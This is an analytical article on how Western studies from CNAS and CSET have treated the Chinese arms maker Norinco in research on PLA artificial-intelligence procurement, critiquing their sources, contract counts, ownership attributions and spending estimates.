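# Norinco in Western Studies of Chinese Military AI Procurement

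## Norinco and the first Western studies, 2017 to 2020

Norinco, short for China North Industries Group Corporation, is a Chinese state-owned arms company best known for land weapons, including tanks and other armoured vehicles, artillery and ammunition. It also has civilian businesses, including oil and chemicals. Since 2017 it has had a small but recurring part in Western research on how China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are adopting artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this research comes from two institutions in Washington: the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Their researchers have no access to Chinese military files, so they work from public sources. The early studies cover Norinco's unmanned vehicles and a striking speech by one of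 its executives. CSET later ranked the company among the PLA's leading AI suppliers.

The group is a parent company with many units. Some are manufacturers, such as Inner Mongolia First Machinery Group, which builds tanks. Others are research institutes that design vehicles, fire-control equipment and command systems, such as the China North Vehicle Research Institute. These units have their own names and can sign their own contracts, so anyone counting contracts has to decide whether to credit an institute's work to the institute or the group.

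The name "Norinco" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the group or to its trading company, China North Industries Corporation, which sells arms abroad. The trading company dates from 1980, while the group took its present form in 1999. English-language writers may also call the group "Ordnance Industry Group", a literal translation of its Chinese name.

The US Defense Department put Norinco on its first list of Chinese military companies in June 2020. A year later it put the group on the successor list, which Congress requires under Section 1260H of the 2021 defence authorisation act, and the January 2025 edition still included it. A law passed in 2023 bars the Pentagon from contracting directly with companies on that list from 30 June 2026. Norinco is also on a separate Treasury list, and Americans have been barred since August 2021 from buying the publicly traded securities of companies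 on it. Washington lists companies for their ties to the Chinese military and its industrial base, so a listing is not evidence that a company can build AI.

### What outsiders can see

The studies draw on several kinds of public material, and it matters a good deal which kind stands behind a given claim.

An executive speaking at a conference says what the company wants the audience to believe. The speech is decent evidence of where the firm means to invest or what it hopes to sell, and poor evidence of anything else. An exhibition display is more concrete, since somebody has at least built an object or a mock-up, but a visitor cannot see what software runs inside it or whether any customer has ordered one. Research papers and patents show which problems engineers are working on, and sometimes how well a method worked in the laboratory, but not whether it led to a usable product.

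Procurement notices are more direct evidence of spending. In a bid solicitation, a military buyer publishes a description of what it wants and asks for offers. This is good evidence of demand, though the buyer may receive no acceptable offer or drop the project. An award notice names the company that won a contract and what it agreed to supply, but does not show whether the company delivered the system or how well it worked. The PLA does not publish its secret contracts, so the notices available to researchers probably overrepresent its less sensitive purchases.

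The first studies had no test results or combat record from which to judge whether a weapon worked.

### The vocabulary of the early studies

Elsa Kania, then an adjunct fellow at CNAS, did much of the foundational research. For *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), she read Chinese press reports, government plans, academic articles, technical journals and patents to find out what the PLA expected of AI. The central term is "intelligentization", the PLA's word for modernising its forces with AI and autonomous systems. PLA writers place it after "informatization", the earlier effort to equip the force with computers, sensors and networks. Informatization left commanders with more data than they could use, and AI is supposed to process that data at machine speed. Kania found discussion of applications ranging from unmanned vehicles and missile guidance to intelligence analysis, war games and advice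 to commanders. Her title comes from PLA writers who foresee a point when the human mind can no longer keep up with the pace of combat.

Kania's other key term is "military-civil fusion", the national strategy of pooling the resources of the PLA, the defence industry, private companies and universities. By Kania's account, the PLA had tended to buy from the established defence industry, and private companies had trouble meeting its standards. Fusion was meant to lower those obstacles for firms such as iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that obtained a licence for military work in 2014. Under this policy, an established group like Norinco could partner with firms that had better AI, or lose business to them.

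Kania returned to the subject in testimony to a congressional commission on 7 June 2019, recorded in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), and again in a paper for the Brookings Institution, *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020). The paper cites the testimony for the point that intelligentization extends beyond AI proper to weapons with adaptive control, meaning controllers that adjust themselves to changing conditions, and weapons with autonomy in only some part of their operation. A Chinese arms maker can therefore call a vehicle "intelligentized" in a brochure even if it has only adaptive control or partial autonomy.

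The PLA's official dictionary of 2011 has a stricter term, "AI weapon", which it defines as a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Kania used that definition in 2020 to ask what the PLA had put into service.

### Norinco's ground vehicles

*Battlefield Singularity* is a long report, and its main text names Norinco twice, both times in a short passage on unmanned ground vehicles.

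The earlier of the two events was in 2014, when Norinco set up a research and development centre for unmanned ground platforms. The centre brought several Norinco units together with a German company, RoboWatch, to develop vehicles for civilian and military use. Kania took this from a report on the centre's founding in a Chinese newspaper, *Science and Technology Daily*. The report shows that Norinco was organising for this work three years before China published its national AI plan, and that it was willing to seek help abroad. Kania does not report any vehicle that came out of the centre.

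Kania also mentions Norinco as a competitor in a contest held by the PLA Army's Equipment Department in the autumn of 2016, in which unmanned ground systems had to carry out tasks such as battlefield reconnaissance. Norinco researchers competed alongside teams from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the National University of Defense Technology, the Academy of Armored Force Engineering and the Beijing Institute of Technology. This is somewhat better evidence than the founding of a centre, because the organiser was part of the likely customer and the machines had to perform tasks. But Kania gives no results, and entering a contest does not show that the army ordered anything. She adds that the army may already have fielded several unmanned combat vehicles, at least on a limited or experimental basis, though she does not name their makers.

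The passage also shows how easily the names get confused. Kania attributes the 2014 centre to "China North Industries Corporation (NORINCO)", the trading company's name, and the 2016 team to "Ordnance Industry Group (NORINCO)", the parent group's. A reader unfamiliar with the company could take these for two firms. A research centre is much more likely to belong to the parent group or one of its institutes than to the trading company, and nothing in the passage suggests that Kania meant to distinguish the two.

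Norinco is missing from the report's appendix, which describes institutions doing military-relevant AI research. The appendix includes three other state-owned defence groups: CETC, which makes military electronics; CASIC, which makes missiles; and AVIC, which makes aircraft. CETC gets particular attention for its drone swarms. It flew 67 small fixed-wing aircraft together in November 2016 and 119 in June 2017. Norinco may well have been behind these companies in AI, but its absence from the appendix doesn't prove it. Kania warns that the appendix is far from a full survey, and a builder of armoured vehicles may publish less about its software than an electronics company does.

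Norinco is, if anything, less prominent in the Brookings paper, published three years later. The main text does not mention it. An endnote lists it with AVIC and CETC as one of three Chinese companies among the world's ten largest arms producers, citing an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, but this ranking concerns size and has no bearing on AI. Kania does discuss equipment in Norinco's line of business. She covers the army's interest in robots and unmanned ground vehicles, which might be used for logistics, and reports that the PLA had converted old tanks to run by remote control or with some autonomy, but again she names no manufacturer.

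More usefully, the 2020 paper explains why such reports are hard to interpret. An unmanned vehicle has no crew, but a person may be steering it by radio, whereas an autonomous vehicle makes some of its decisions itself. Kania points out that the level of autonomy is hard to judge from appearance alone. An empty tank crossing a proving ground looks the same whether a person is steering it remotely or it is steering itself. She concluded that there was no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon fully meeting its own definition of an AI weapon, although some systems did comparable things.

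Chinese disclosures may be meant to mislead, in which case outsiders would overrate the capabilities disclosed. But Kania also thought it very likely that PLA capabilities went well beyond what open sources could reveal.

### Zeng Yi at the Xiangshan Forum

The best-known link between Norinco and military AI in these years is a speech on the future of war that Zeng Yi gave on 25 October 2018 at the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, a security meeting. Gregory Allen attended the forum on one of four trips he made to China in the second half of 2018 to go to conferences and meet officials, military researchers and company executives. He reported on the trips in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). In the main text, Allen describes Zeng as a senior executive at China's third-largest defence company but doesn't name the company. An endnote identifies it as Norinco, third in China by revenue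 and ninth in the world.

Allen quotes Zeng as saying, "In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting," and calling the growing military use of AI "inevitable". Zeng compared mechanised equipment to the human hand and the AI systems of future wars to the brain. AI, Zeng said, might "completely change the current command structure, which is dominated by humans", to one dominated by an "AI cluster". Zeng also expected AI to produce "leapfrog development" in military technology, in which a country that is behind can skip a stage and come out ahead.

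The forecast about 2025 is less well supported. Allen writes that Zeng predicted lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by that year, but this is a paraphrase, and the quotation marks begin only after it. Allen gives no transcript or published text of the speech. Zeng may have used those words, or Allen may have condensed a vaguer remark about unmanned equipment. It is reasonable to believe that Zeng named the year 2025, since Allen would have had little reason to invent it, but presenting the sentence as a direct quotation from Zeng would go too far.

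Zeng's speech is quite good evidence of what Norinco wanted the Chinese officers and foreign guests at the forum to hear. It also fits the company's conduct, since Norinco had opened its unmanned-vehicle centre four years before. But a company that hopes to sell unmanned weapons has an obvious interest in telling customers that such weapons are inevitable, and Zeng could not commit the PLA to anything. Allen's CNAS report presents the speech as the expectations of the company "(and China's)", but the claim about China needs other evidence.

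Allen also cites military sources, which are better evidence of the PLA's aims than an arms executive. The day before Zeng's speech, Major General Ding Xiangrong, of the office that serves China's top military command, told the forum that China meant to narrow the gap with the leading military powers by exploiting information technology and "intelligent technology". A 2016 article from the command's joint operations centre described AI as having great potential in combat command. Neither source goes as far as Zeng on the disappearance of human fighters. Allen also met Chinese officials who worried about an AI arms race, and one senior PLA scholar who favoured something like arms control for military robots. Allen warns that any generalisation about China's leadership is bound to oversimplify, and Zeng's speech is best read as one confident view among several.

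Allen and Kania also disagree about how far to trust arms makers' claims. Allen writes that Chinese firms were already selling armed drones with significant combat autonomy. The example is the Blowfish A2, a 38-kilogram drone that Ziyan had sold to the United Arab Emirates, and the description of its capabilities comes from Ziyan's website. Kania, writing about the same company, notes that nobody can confirm these capabilities beyond its own marketing. Kania seems right, since neither the sale nor the website establishes how much the drone does without an operator.

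### The forecast after 2025

The year named in the forecast has now passed, and whether Zeng was right depends heavily on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon.

In April 2018, six months before the forum, China's delegation to United Nations talks offered a very narrow definition of autonomous weapons. The weapon had to be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Kania observed that no military appeared to want a weapon that its operators could not stop, so by this definition Zeng's forecast was almost bound to fail, and it has failed. The broadest definition would count every weapon with some autonomous function. Kania cites an estimate that at least 154 such systems already existed worldwide by 2020, so by that definition Zeng was predicting something that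 had more or less happened.

The Pentagon's definition, which Kania also cites, is a fairer test. It covers weapons that select and attack targets by themselves after a person has switched them on. Public evidence does not show that such weapons had become common in the Chinese military by 2025. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET paper from June 2024, Bresnick still found it difficult to form a comprehensive picture of how far either the Chinese or the American military had got in developing and adopting AI.

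The nearest thing to support for Zeng is a PLA exercise that Singer and Graham (2025) describe in *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle*. In the exercise, a Norinco system sent out drones, used their data to model the battlefield and track targets, drew up strike plans and distributed firing information. The system resembles Zeng's AI "brain" more than a battlefield without people, and their account leaves unclear whether an officer approved each strike. Zeng was broadly right about where Norinco was heading, but the date remains unsupported.

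### Ambitions without receipts

Kania and Allen both acknowledged the limits of their evidence. Kania called her 2017 analysis "necessarily somewhat speculative". She wrote that it was not feasible to assess how sophisticated the reported advances were without more technical detail, and that total funding was hard to estimate credibly. In his CNAS report, Allen put Chinese government spending on AI, civilian and military together, in the tens of billions of dollars, but noted that the total is not public.

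The early studies mention a few purchases. Kania's 2017 report describes a deep-learning workstation that a computer institute at the National University of Defense Technology bought in July 2017, and a high-speed unmanned patrol boat that the Chinese coast guard had reportedly acquired from Yunzhou, a private company. It also describes a number of AI projects funded by the PLA, though for several of these Kania offers the sources only on request. Kania gathered these examples from a wide reading of the press and technical literature, and there is no way to tell how typical they were. None is a PLA purchase of AI from Norinco.

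By 2020, these studies had shown that Norinco had a research centre for unmanned vehicles, had entered an army contest, and employed an executive who held strong views on the future of war. They had not shown what, if anything, the PLA was paying Norinco for. Chinese military buyers had been publishing solicitations and award notices throughout this period, and CSET's researchers studied these next, starting with 343 contracts from 2020.

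## The 2021 CSET study and the one contract it credits to Norinco

In October 2021 CSET published *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), its first large study of what the PLA was buying. The researchers used notices that Chinese military units and state-owned arms companies had issued during 2020. They reasoned that a military that spends limited money on a product must think it useful.

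The 2021 CSET study credits Norinco with only one contract, for a system that packs bullets, but company records show that the contractor almost certainly belonged to a different arms group.

### From 66,207 notices to 343 contracts

The collection held 66,207 notices, published between 30 March and 1 December 2020, including both requests for offers and awards. The authors relied mainly on the 21,086 awards and kept the 18,354 that were public, meaning that the notice could include details such as the buyer, the budget and the winner. The other awards were marked confidential or secret, and the collection has little more than a title for each. The study's table of notices instead adds up to 18,573 public awards, but the difference is too small to change any result.

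The study calls all of these "PLA contracts", which is a little misleading because the five service branches awarded only 3,726 of them. The other 14,628 came from state-owned defence companies, regional commands, and military research institutes and universities. Some of the contracts therefore record one arms company buying from another, and a Norinco institute could in principle be either the buyer or the supplier.

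The researchers next searched the contract titles for 14 keywords, including the Chinese words for "algorithm", "automatic", "unmanned", "robot", "prediction" and "learning", and found 523 matches. They reviewed these by hand and discarded 180. "Learning", for instance, had matched military education as well as machine learning, and "automatic" had matched ordinary factory machinery. That left 343 contracts, or 1.9 percent of the public awards.

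The study defines AI broadly. It counted off-the-shelf drones and "intelligent" weather monitoring and power distribution, but excluded drone moulds, wing parts, "intelligent welding systems" and "automatic drilling equipment". One of its examples of a contract that counted is for research on how deep a projectile penetrates, using algorithms based on seismic imaging. Fedasiuk and colleagues explain that they used a broad definition because the notices contain very little technical detail and Chinese engineers often use the words for "unmanned" and "autonomous" interchangeably. The 343 contracts are best understood as purchases described in terms of AI and autonomy, and it is unknown how many involved machine learning.

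Finally, the authors sorted the contracts by use and checked their sorting with Elicit, a research assistant that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They gave Elicit their labels for some of the contracts as examples, and it labelled the rest. Its labels first matched theirs in 50 percent of cases. One author then reviewed the disagreements, changed some labels and ran Elicit again, and agreement rose to 62 percent. The authors kept their own labels for the contracts where the two still differed.

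This is weak support for the labels. The rise from 50 to 62 percent came after an author had revised the labels with Elicit's answers in view, so the second figure is not an independent check. But GPT-3 may have been bad at classifying terse procurement titles, in which case the disagreement is weak evidence about the authors' accuracy. In either case, the totals for each use are uncertain. The overall count of 343 depends less on this exercise, because moving a drone simulator from "training" to "vehicles" does not remove it from the sample. The authors also had Elicit search 1,000 rows of the original data for contracts the keywords had missed. It flagged a few, but on inspection none involved AI.

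### Who bought and who sold

Intelligent and autonomous vehicles were the largest group, with 121 contracts, most of them for aircraft. Intelligence and surveillance accounted for 63, and maintenance and logistics for 38. Command and control, the field Zeng Yi had discussed at the Xiangshan Forum, accounted for only 15, and automated target recognition for 14.

Norinco is not in the study's table of top buyers. The largest buyer is CASC, a state-owned maker of rockets and satellites, with 82 contracts, more than any branch of the armed forces. The table lists only buyers with at least three contracts and covers 326 of the study's 343, so all of Norinco's units together account for at most 17, and probably far fewer.

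Norinco is also missing from the table of top suppliers, but that absence means much less. The notices named 273 different suppliers for 331 contracts, and most suppliers won only one. Three contracts were enough to get on the table, and four were enough to share first place, as the electronics group CETC, Harbin Engineering University and two lesser-known companies did. According to a note, the buyers' table combines the subsidiaries of groups such as CASC, but the suppliers' table has no such note. If several Norinco institutes had won one or two contracts each under their own names, none would have appeared, even if together they had won more than CETC.

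The suppliers in the data could include such institutes. Subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises made up 24.5 percent of the suppliers, or about 67 organisations, and the study names only some of them. CSET put the raw contract data on GitHub, so anyone with a good list of Norinco's units could search for them.

The study's main finding about suppliers was that 166 of the 273 suppliers, or 61 percent, were private companies. Two-thirds of these were founded in 2010 or later, and most had fewer than 50 employees. The study presents this as a success for military-civil fusion and as evidence against the common view that bloated state groups dominate Chinese arms procurement. The finding is sound as a count of firms, but it doesn't show how much of the money went to them. Small firms are likely to do best in the small, unclassified purchases that the PLA is willing to publish, and a state group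 could have won a single secret contract worth more than the whole sample.

CSET also found that only 22 of the 273 suppliers, or 8 percent, were on American control lists. It checked the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and the Pentagon and Treasury lists that include Norinco. It concluded that controls aimed at named companies miss most of the firms that sell AI equipment to the PLA, and that some of those firms make a business of reselling foreign goods. One of them, Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, distributes American and Japanese measuring instruments. It was on none of the lists when it won a contract in August 2020 to supply intelligent sensor equipment to CASC.

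The 8 percent figure needs careful reading for the big state groups, because the study's chart puts suppliers with a listed parent company in a separate category. A Norinco institute trading under its own name could fall into that category even if no list named it directly. Depending on the list, between 83.5 and 91.2 percent of suppliers were not listed and had no listed parent, so the gap that the study raises as a concern remains even if suppliers with listed parents are counted as covered.

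### The packaging system

Norinco was most likely to appear among the purchases of the PLA Ground Force, the main user of tanks and artillery. The Ground Force awarded 58 of the AI-related contracts, which made up 8.5 percent of its public equipment contracts, the highest share of any service. Its most expensive AI-related contract, worth $890,000, went to a CASC company for a drone swarm. In June 2020 the Ground Force ordered an autonomous tanker truck, which is rather close to Norinco's own line of work, from Beijing Laser Bofeng, which specialises in connected vehicles.

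The contract credited to Norinco is in the study's second appendix, in a paragraph on predictive maintenance. The Ground Force paid Chongqing Jialing Special Equipment $275,000 for a "self-organized network intelligent packaging system" for bullets. Fedasiuk and colleagues describe Jialing as a wholly owned subsidiary of "China North Industries Corporation (NORINCO)", which is the trading company's name, though they presumably meant the group.

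It is hard to see this packaging line as AI in any strong sense. "Self-organized network" suggests machines that connect to one another without much manual set-up, and "intelligent" in a Chinese equipment title can mean little more than automated. The line might well use a camera and a trained model to spot damaged cartridges, but the study mentions neither. Predictive maintenance normally means forecasting when equipment will fail, so the label fits a contract for packing bullets only because the category also covers logistics.

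The study's own rules also suggest that this contract should not count as AI. The study excluded "intelligent welding systems" because they had no clear connection to AI, and an "intelligent" packaging system seems no better qualified. The notice may have contained something that justified including it. The study's chapter on logistics refers to Ground Force orders for "intelligent procurement systems for bullets", which could be the same contract in a different translation. A system that orders ammunition by predicting demand would have a better claim to be AI than one that packages it. As the appendix describes it, however, the contract is for factory automation, unrelated to the unmanned weapons that Norinco executives were talking about.

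### Who owned Chongqing Jialing

The company appears to have belonged to China South Industries Group, a separate state-owned arms maker that also controls the carmaker Changan. China South publishes its disclosures under its Chinese name, 中国兵器装备集团, and two of them list its subsidiaries.

China South signed the earlier report, 中国兵器装备集团's *重庆建设汽车系统股份有限公司收购报告书* (2018), in October 2018, when it took direct control of a maker of car air-conditioning compressors. Chongqing Jialing Special Equipment is number 27 on the report's list of wholly owned subsidiaries. The later report, 中国兵器装备集团's *安徽长城军工股份有限公司收购报告书* (2023), appeared in April 2023 and covers the takeover of an arms maker in Anhui province. It also lists Chongqing Jialing Special Equipment as wholly owned, with the same registered capital of 78.1 million yuan. The business it lists for the company includes special vehicles, car parts and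 hunting cartridges, so a contract to pack bullets would have suited the company.

The packaging contract dates from 2020, between these two reports. The study can be right only if China South transferred the company to Norinco after October 2018 and got it back by April 2023. That is possible, but there is no sign of it. China South's control of another Jialing company also suggests that it was the owner. In a board notice of March 2018, the motorcycle maker 中国嘉陵 (2018), or China Jialing, named China South as its controlling shareholder.

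The study's endnote 238 cites a bond prospectus, accessed on 28 May 2021, as the source for the ownership and attributes it to China North Industries Corporation. The prospectus's title translates as "Public issuance of 2021 short-term corporate bonds (first tranche) to professional investors". China South completed an issue with exactly that Chinese title on 26 April 2021, according to *关于中国兵器装备集团有限公司公司债券的临时受托管理事务报告* (2021), a report by 中信建投证券, the securities firm acting as the bondholders' trustee. Other issuers could have used the same stock wording, so the match alone proves little, but together with the ownership records it suggests that the study used the right document and mistranslated the issuer's name.

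It would be easy to confuse Norinco with China South. Norinco's Chinese name, printed as 中国兵器工业集团 on the cover of its annual bond report, *公司债券2016年年度报告* (2017), differs from China South's by a single two-character word. Norinco is literally the "Ordnance Industry Group" and China South the "Ordnance Equipment Group". Several of China South's subsidiaries also have "North" in their names, including a motorcycle maker called Luoyang North.

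The error does not affect the study's general findings, because China South is also a state-owned defence group and Chongqing Jialing still belongs among the 24.5 percent. But it matters a great deal to anyone using the study as evidence about Norinco, because this contract is the only AI sale to the PLA that the published text attributes to the company.

### From 1.9 percent to $1.6 billion

The study's most quotable number is its estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. The authors got there in a few steps. China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion. In 2017, the last year with a published breakdown, 41 percent of the budget went on equipment, and they assumed that the share had stayed the same, which gives about $86 billion. They then multiplied this by the proportion of public contract awards that were related to AI:

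0.019 × $86 billion ≈ $1.6 billion

The calculation uses 1.9 percent, a share of contracts, as a share of money. The two are equal only if the average AI contract costs as much as the average equipment purchase. If AI contracts average half that size, the estimate falls to about $800 million, and if they average a tenth, to about $160 million. The study gives the average for AI contracts, about $240,000, but not for equipment contracts overall. Since the $86 billion also pays for warships and fighter aircraft, the typical AI contract in this sample is probably far below the average for the whole budget.

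Of the 343 contracts in the sample, 205 listed a price, and these came to $49 million. If the unpriced contracts were of similar size, the total would be about $82 million for the eight months, or about $120 million for a full year, which is less than a tenth of the $1.6 billion estimate. The rest of the estimate is an inference about purchases outside the sample.

The result also depends on whose contracts are counted. The 1.9 percent figure includes thousands of purchases by state-owned companies, which may buy differently from the PLA. Among the five service branches alone, the AI share was 5 percent, and the same multiplication would give $4.3 billion.

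Fedasiuk and colleagues call their estimate a floor because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and much of the money for a new technology goes into research rather than off-the-shelf equipment. Both are reasonable grounds for thinking the true figure is higher, but they don't make the estimate a floor, because the assumption about contract size could have inflated it by more. At best, the method can give roughly an order of magnitude. An earlier paper from the same centre had put Chinese defence-related AI research at no more than about $2.7 billion in 2018, and Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded from the two results that annual spending was in the low billions. The results agree only loosely, since one covers equipment and the other research.

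They also judged that China probably spends about as much as the United States. For 2020, they cite US spending of $800 million to $1.3 billion on AI and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. The Chinese estimate covers both categories, so it should be compared with the US total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, a range that lies mostly above the Chinese one.

Endnote 41 gives the total for the 205 priced contracts as "3.5 billion RMB ($49 million USD)", but the yuan figure is evidently a misprint and should be about 350 million. At the exchange rate of about seven yuan to the dollar used elsewhere in the study, $49 million is roughly 343 million yuan, and multiplying 205 contracts by the average of 1.7 million yuan gives nearly the same total. The error does not affect the $1.6 billion figure, which the authors calculated without using this total, but anyone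 who quotes the yuan figure will overstate the observed spending tenfold.

### Why Norinco's main products would not appear

Besides tanks and artillery, Norinco makes air-defence weapons for the army and supplies all the services with "intelligent" munitions and electro-optical equipment, according to a brochure from its graduate school (兵器研究生院), *中国兵器工业集团宣传简介*. The largest AI contract with a listed price in the 2020 sample was worth $3 million, for a platform to manage drone data. A company that mainly sells whole weapons would hardly appear in a sample of such small purchases.

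Secrecy is the most obvious reason the study credits Norinco with only one contract. About 12 percent of the award notices in the collection were confidential or secret, and Fedasiuk and colleagues left these out. They also thought it likely that the Chinese equivalents of America's major acquisition programmes, and the most significant command-and-control projects, were classified or otherwise missing from their data. Norinco later showed its most ambitious system in command and control.

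The keyword search also tends to miss AI that is bought as one component of a large weapon. A contract for a new armoured vehicle might include a computer that recognises targets, but it would enter the sample only if its title contained one of the 14 words. The search will usually find software that a unit buys by itself from a small company with "intelligent" in its product name. The method would therefore favour new private firms over Norinco even if no contracts were secret.

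The authors do not claim to have a complete record of PLA purchases. They describe awards as things the PLA "ostensibly received" and acknowledge that ambiguous titles often left the nature of a purchase unclear. These limits matter less for their main question, which was what sorts of AI the PLA was buying in the open. Several hundred dated contracts with named winners are much better evidence of that than speeches and journal articles. They are also easier to check. For example, the study named Chongqing Jialing as a contractor and cited a source for its ownership, so an outsider can check the claim and find the mistake.

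The 2020 data provide little information about Norinco. They include no confirmed sale by the company, and the selection method would probably have missed its most important sales. CSET assembled a sample with more contracts from more years for a study it published in 2025, and that sample had a better chance of including them.

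## The 2025 CSET study that ranks Norinco among the top suppliers

CSET's next study of PLA awards covered more than eight times as many AI contracts, and this time Norinco ranked near the top. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related award notices published between January 2023 and December 2024. The study found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract and looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more. Among state-owned enterprises, only the electronics group CETC and the rocket maker CASC won more contracts than Norinco.

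The 2025 CSET study is the best public evidence so far that Norinco regularly sells AI-related goods to the PLA. It is much weaker evidence that the company's AI business has grown since 2020, because the two CSET studies counted suppliers differently.

### How CSET chose the contracts

The researchers searched for candidate notices using several hundred Chinese terms, ranging from "neural network" and "target recognition" to "unmanned" and "robot". They then classified each candidate in two ways. They checked its project title against a list of words that marked a contract as AI-related and a list of words that marked it as something else, and they used OpenAI's language model gpt-4.1-mini to assess the notice against a written definition of AI. If the two methods agreed, the researchers accepted the result; otherwise, a person read the notice and decided.

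The study defines AI-related notices broadly, though it excludes medical systems. A notice qualifies if it "may involve" developing or using AI systems, covers hardware that may contain or support them, or concerns collecting, processing or labelling data. The title words that counted in favour of AI include "data", "software", "server", "simulation" and "analysis", so an ordinary purchase of servers could enter the dataset if the model also accepted it. People read only the notices on which the two methods disagreed, so nobody had to review such a case. McFaul and colleagues checked part of the model's work by hand and describe it as accurate, but they give no error rate.

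The list of non-AI words includes "unmanned vehicle chassis platform", a product that Norinco, which builds armoured vehicles, is well placed to sell. Excluding it is reasonable because a chassis need not contain any AI, and such a contract could still be included if the model accepted it and the human reviewer agreed. But the rule probably favours electronics and software companies over vehicle makers. "Equipment" is also on the non-AI list, while "drone" is on the AI list, and the researchers do not explain how they treated a title that contained both.

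### Crediting subsidiaries to their parents

The researchers used the same model to extract the title, price, winner and bidders from each notice. They then checked the website and business registration records of every organisation that had won at least two contracts. If a company reported on its website that it belonged to a larger group, they credited its contracts to the group. This reduced 439 repeat winners to 338.

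The effect of the parent rule is clearest with CETC. Its 54th Research Institute won seven contracts and its Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering won five. Listed separately, the two institutes would be middling suppliers, but the rule adds their 12 contracts to CETC's total of 90.

For companies with only one contract, the researchers looked for a parent only if the first four characters of the company's name matched those of one of the 338. This test is awkward for Norinco because its Chinese name, 中国兵器工业集团, starts with the same four characters as that of China South, the separate arms group whose subsidiary the 2021 study almost certainly credited to Norinco. The test would bring up units of both groups, which someone would then have to tell apart. It could also miss a Norinco factory that won a single contract under a name beginning with its city or province.

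Another gap is that the study would treat a subsidiary whose website does not mention its parent as a "nontraditional vendor", its term for a company that does not itself report state ownership. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese corporate structures are opaque and that they have not captured all ownership ties. On balance, these gaps seem more likely to have lowered Norinco's total than raised it, though a confusion with China South would have the opposite effect.

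### Norinco's place in the ranking

Norinco won at least 26 contracts in the two years. The shipbuilding group CSSC and the aircraft maker AVIC, which come after it in the study's list of leading state groups, also won at least 26 each. A few misattributed contracts may therefore be enough to change the order of third, fourth and fifth place.

Norinco's third place also represents only a small share of a fragmented market. Its total lies between 26 and CETC's 90, or about 1 to 3 percent of all the notices, and the top 25 suppliers together won only 23 percent. The ranking covers only state-owned enterprises, so it leaves out the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which the study classes as a research institution, and Northwestern Polytechnical University. The academy's institutes won 92 contracts, slightly more than CETC, and the university won 33.

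The study gives very little information about what Norinco sold. It describes several contracts won by the other two leading state groups, CASC and CETC. Rainbow UAV Technology, a CASC subsidiary, won four, including one for a ground-control simulator for a drone. The CETC institute in Nanjing won a $5.1 million contract for a big-data information system. Neither the main text nor the methodological appendix describes a Norinco contract or names a Norinco subsidiary that won one, so the group's contracts could be for target-recognition software, drone simulators, data servers or some mixture of these.

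The missing detail also makes the result harder to check than the Jialing contract. The 2025 total includes more contracts, so one misattribution would matter much less, but readers have to trust that the researchers assigned the subsidiaries correctly. The study does at least use the parent group's full English name, China North Industries Group Corporation, rather than the trading company's.

### Has Norinco's AI business grown?

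In the 2021 study Norinco had one contract, which was probably not its own. In the 2025 study it was among the top suppliers. Much else changed between the two studies, so the rise may be less dramatic than it looks.

| | 2021 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to November 2020 | January 2023 to December 2024, with some early records missing |
| AI-related awards | 343 | 2,857 |
| Average listed price | about $240,000 | about $256,000 |
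| Selection | 14 keywords, then manual review | several hundred keywords, a language model, and manual review of disagreements |
| Buyers | PLA units and many state-owned companies | mostly the PLA |
| Suppliers' subsidiaries | no stated rule for combining them | credited to self-reported parents |
| Contracts credited to CETC | 4 | 90 |

If Norinco's own AI work had surged, it should have risen while the other state groups stayed roughly where they were, but they rose together. CASC, AVIC and CSSC were also missing from the 2021 table of top suppliers, and CETC's total grew more than 22-fold in a dataset about eight times as large. Every large state group may have boomed at once, but the parent rule is a simpler explanation. CETC has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, so counting them together greatly increases its total.

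Sample size explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. If Norinco won 26 of 2,857 contracts, the same share of the 2020 sample would have been about three contracts. Spread over three institutes, those would have fallen below the 2021 table's cut-off. Norinco's market share may therefore not have changed, even though the company is nearly absent from the first study.

The 2025 study's wider definition of AI, which includes virtual reality, smart manufacturing and data processing, probably also contributed, though it is unclear whether it helped Norinco more than its rivals. Even the 2020 bullet-packaging contract might have qualified, since "self-organization" is one of the title words that count towards classifying a contract as AI.

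The mix of buyers may have helped Norinco more directly. In 2020 the largest buyer was CASC, a state-owned aerospace company. According to the notes accompanying CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, official procurement records treat state-owned defence companies as extensions of the PLA. In the 2025 dataset the buyer was usually the PLA itself. Norinco's main customer is the army, so it should do better in a sample with more military buyers and fewer aerospace companies.

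Some evidence suggests real growth in the market. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023, and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this an increase of 16 percent, but their own figures give 20 percent. The total value rose by 12.5 percent. This comparison is much more reliable than one between 2020 and 2024, because both years went through the same selection process. But the study does not divide Norinco's contracts by year, so we can't tell whether the company shared in the growth.

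Recounting the 2020 data would be a better test. Applying the 2025 parent rule to the suppliers named in CSET's published notices would show how many contracts Norinco's institutes had won. The recount would have to use the Chinese text, since CSET warns that its machine translations are especially poor with the names of companies and military organisations. For now, most of Norinco's rise most likely comes from better counting and a larger sample, with an unknown amount due to growth.

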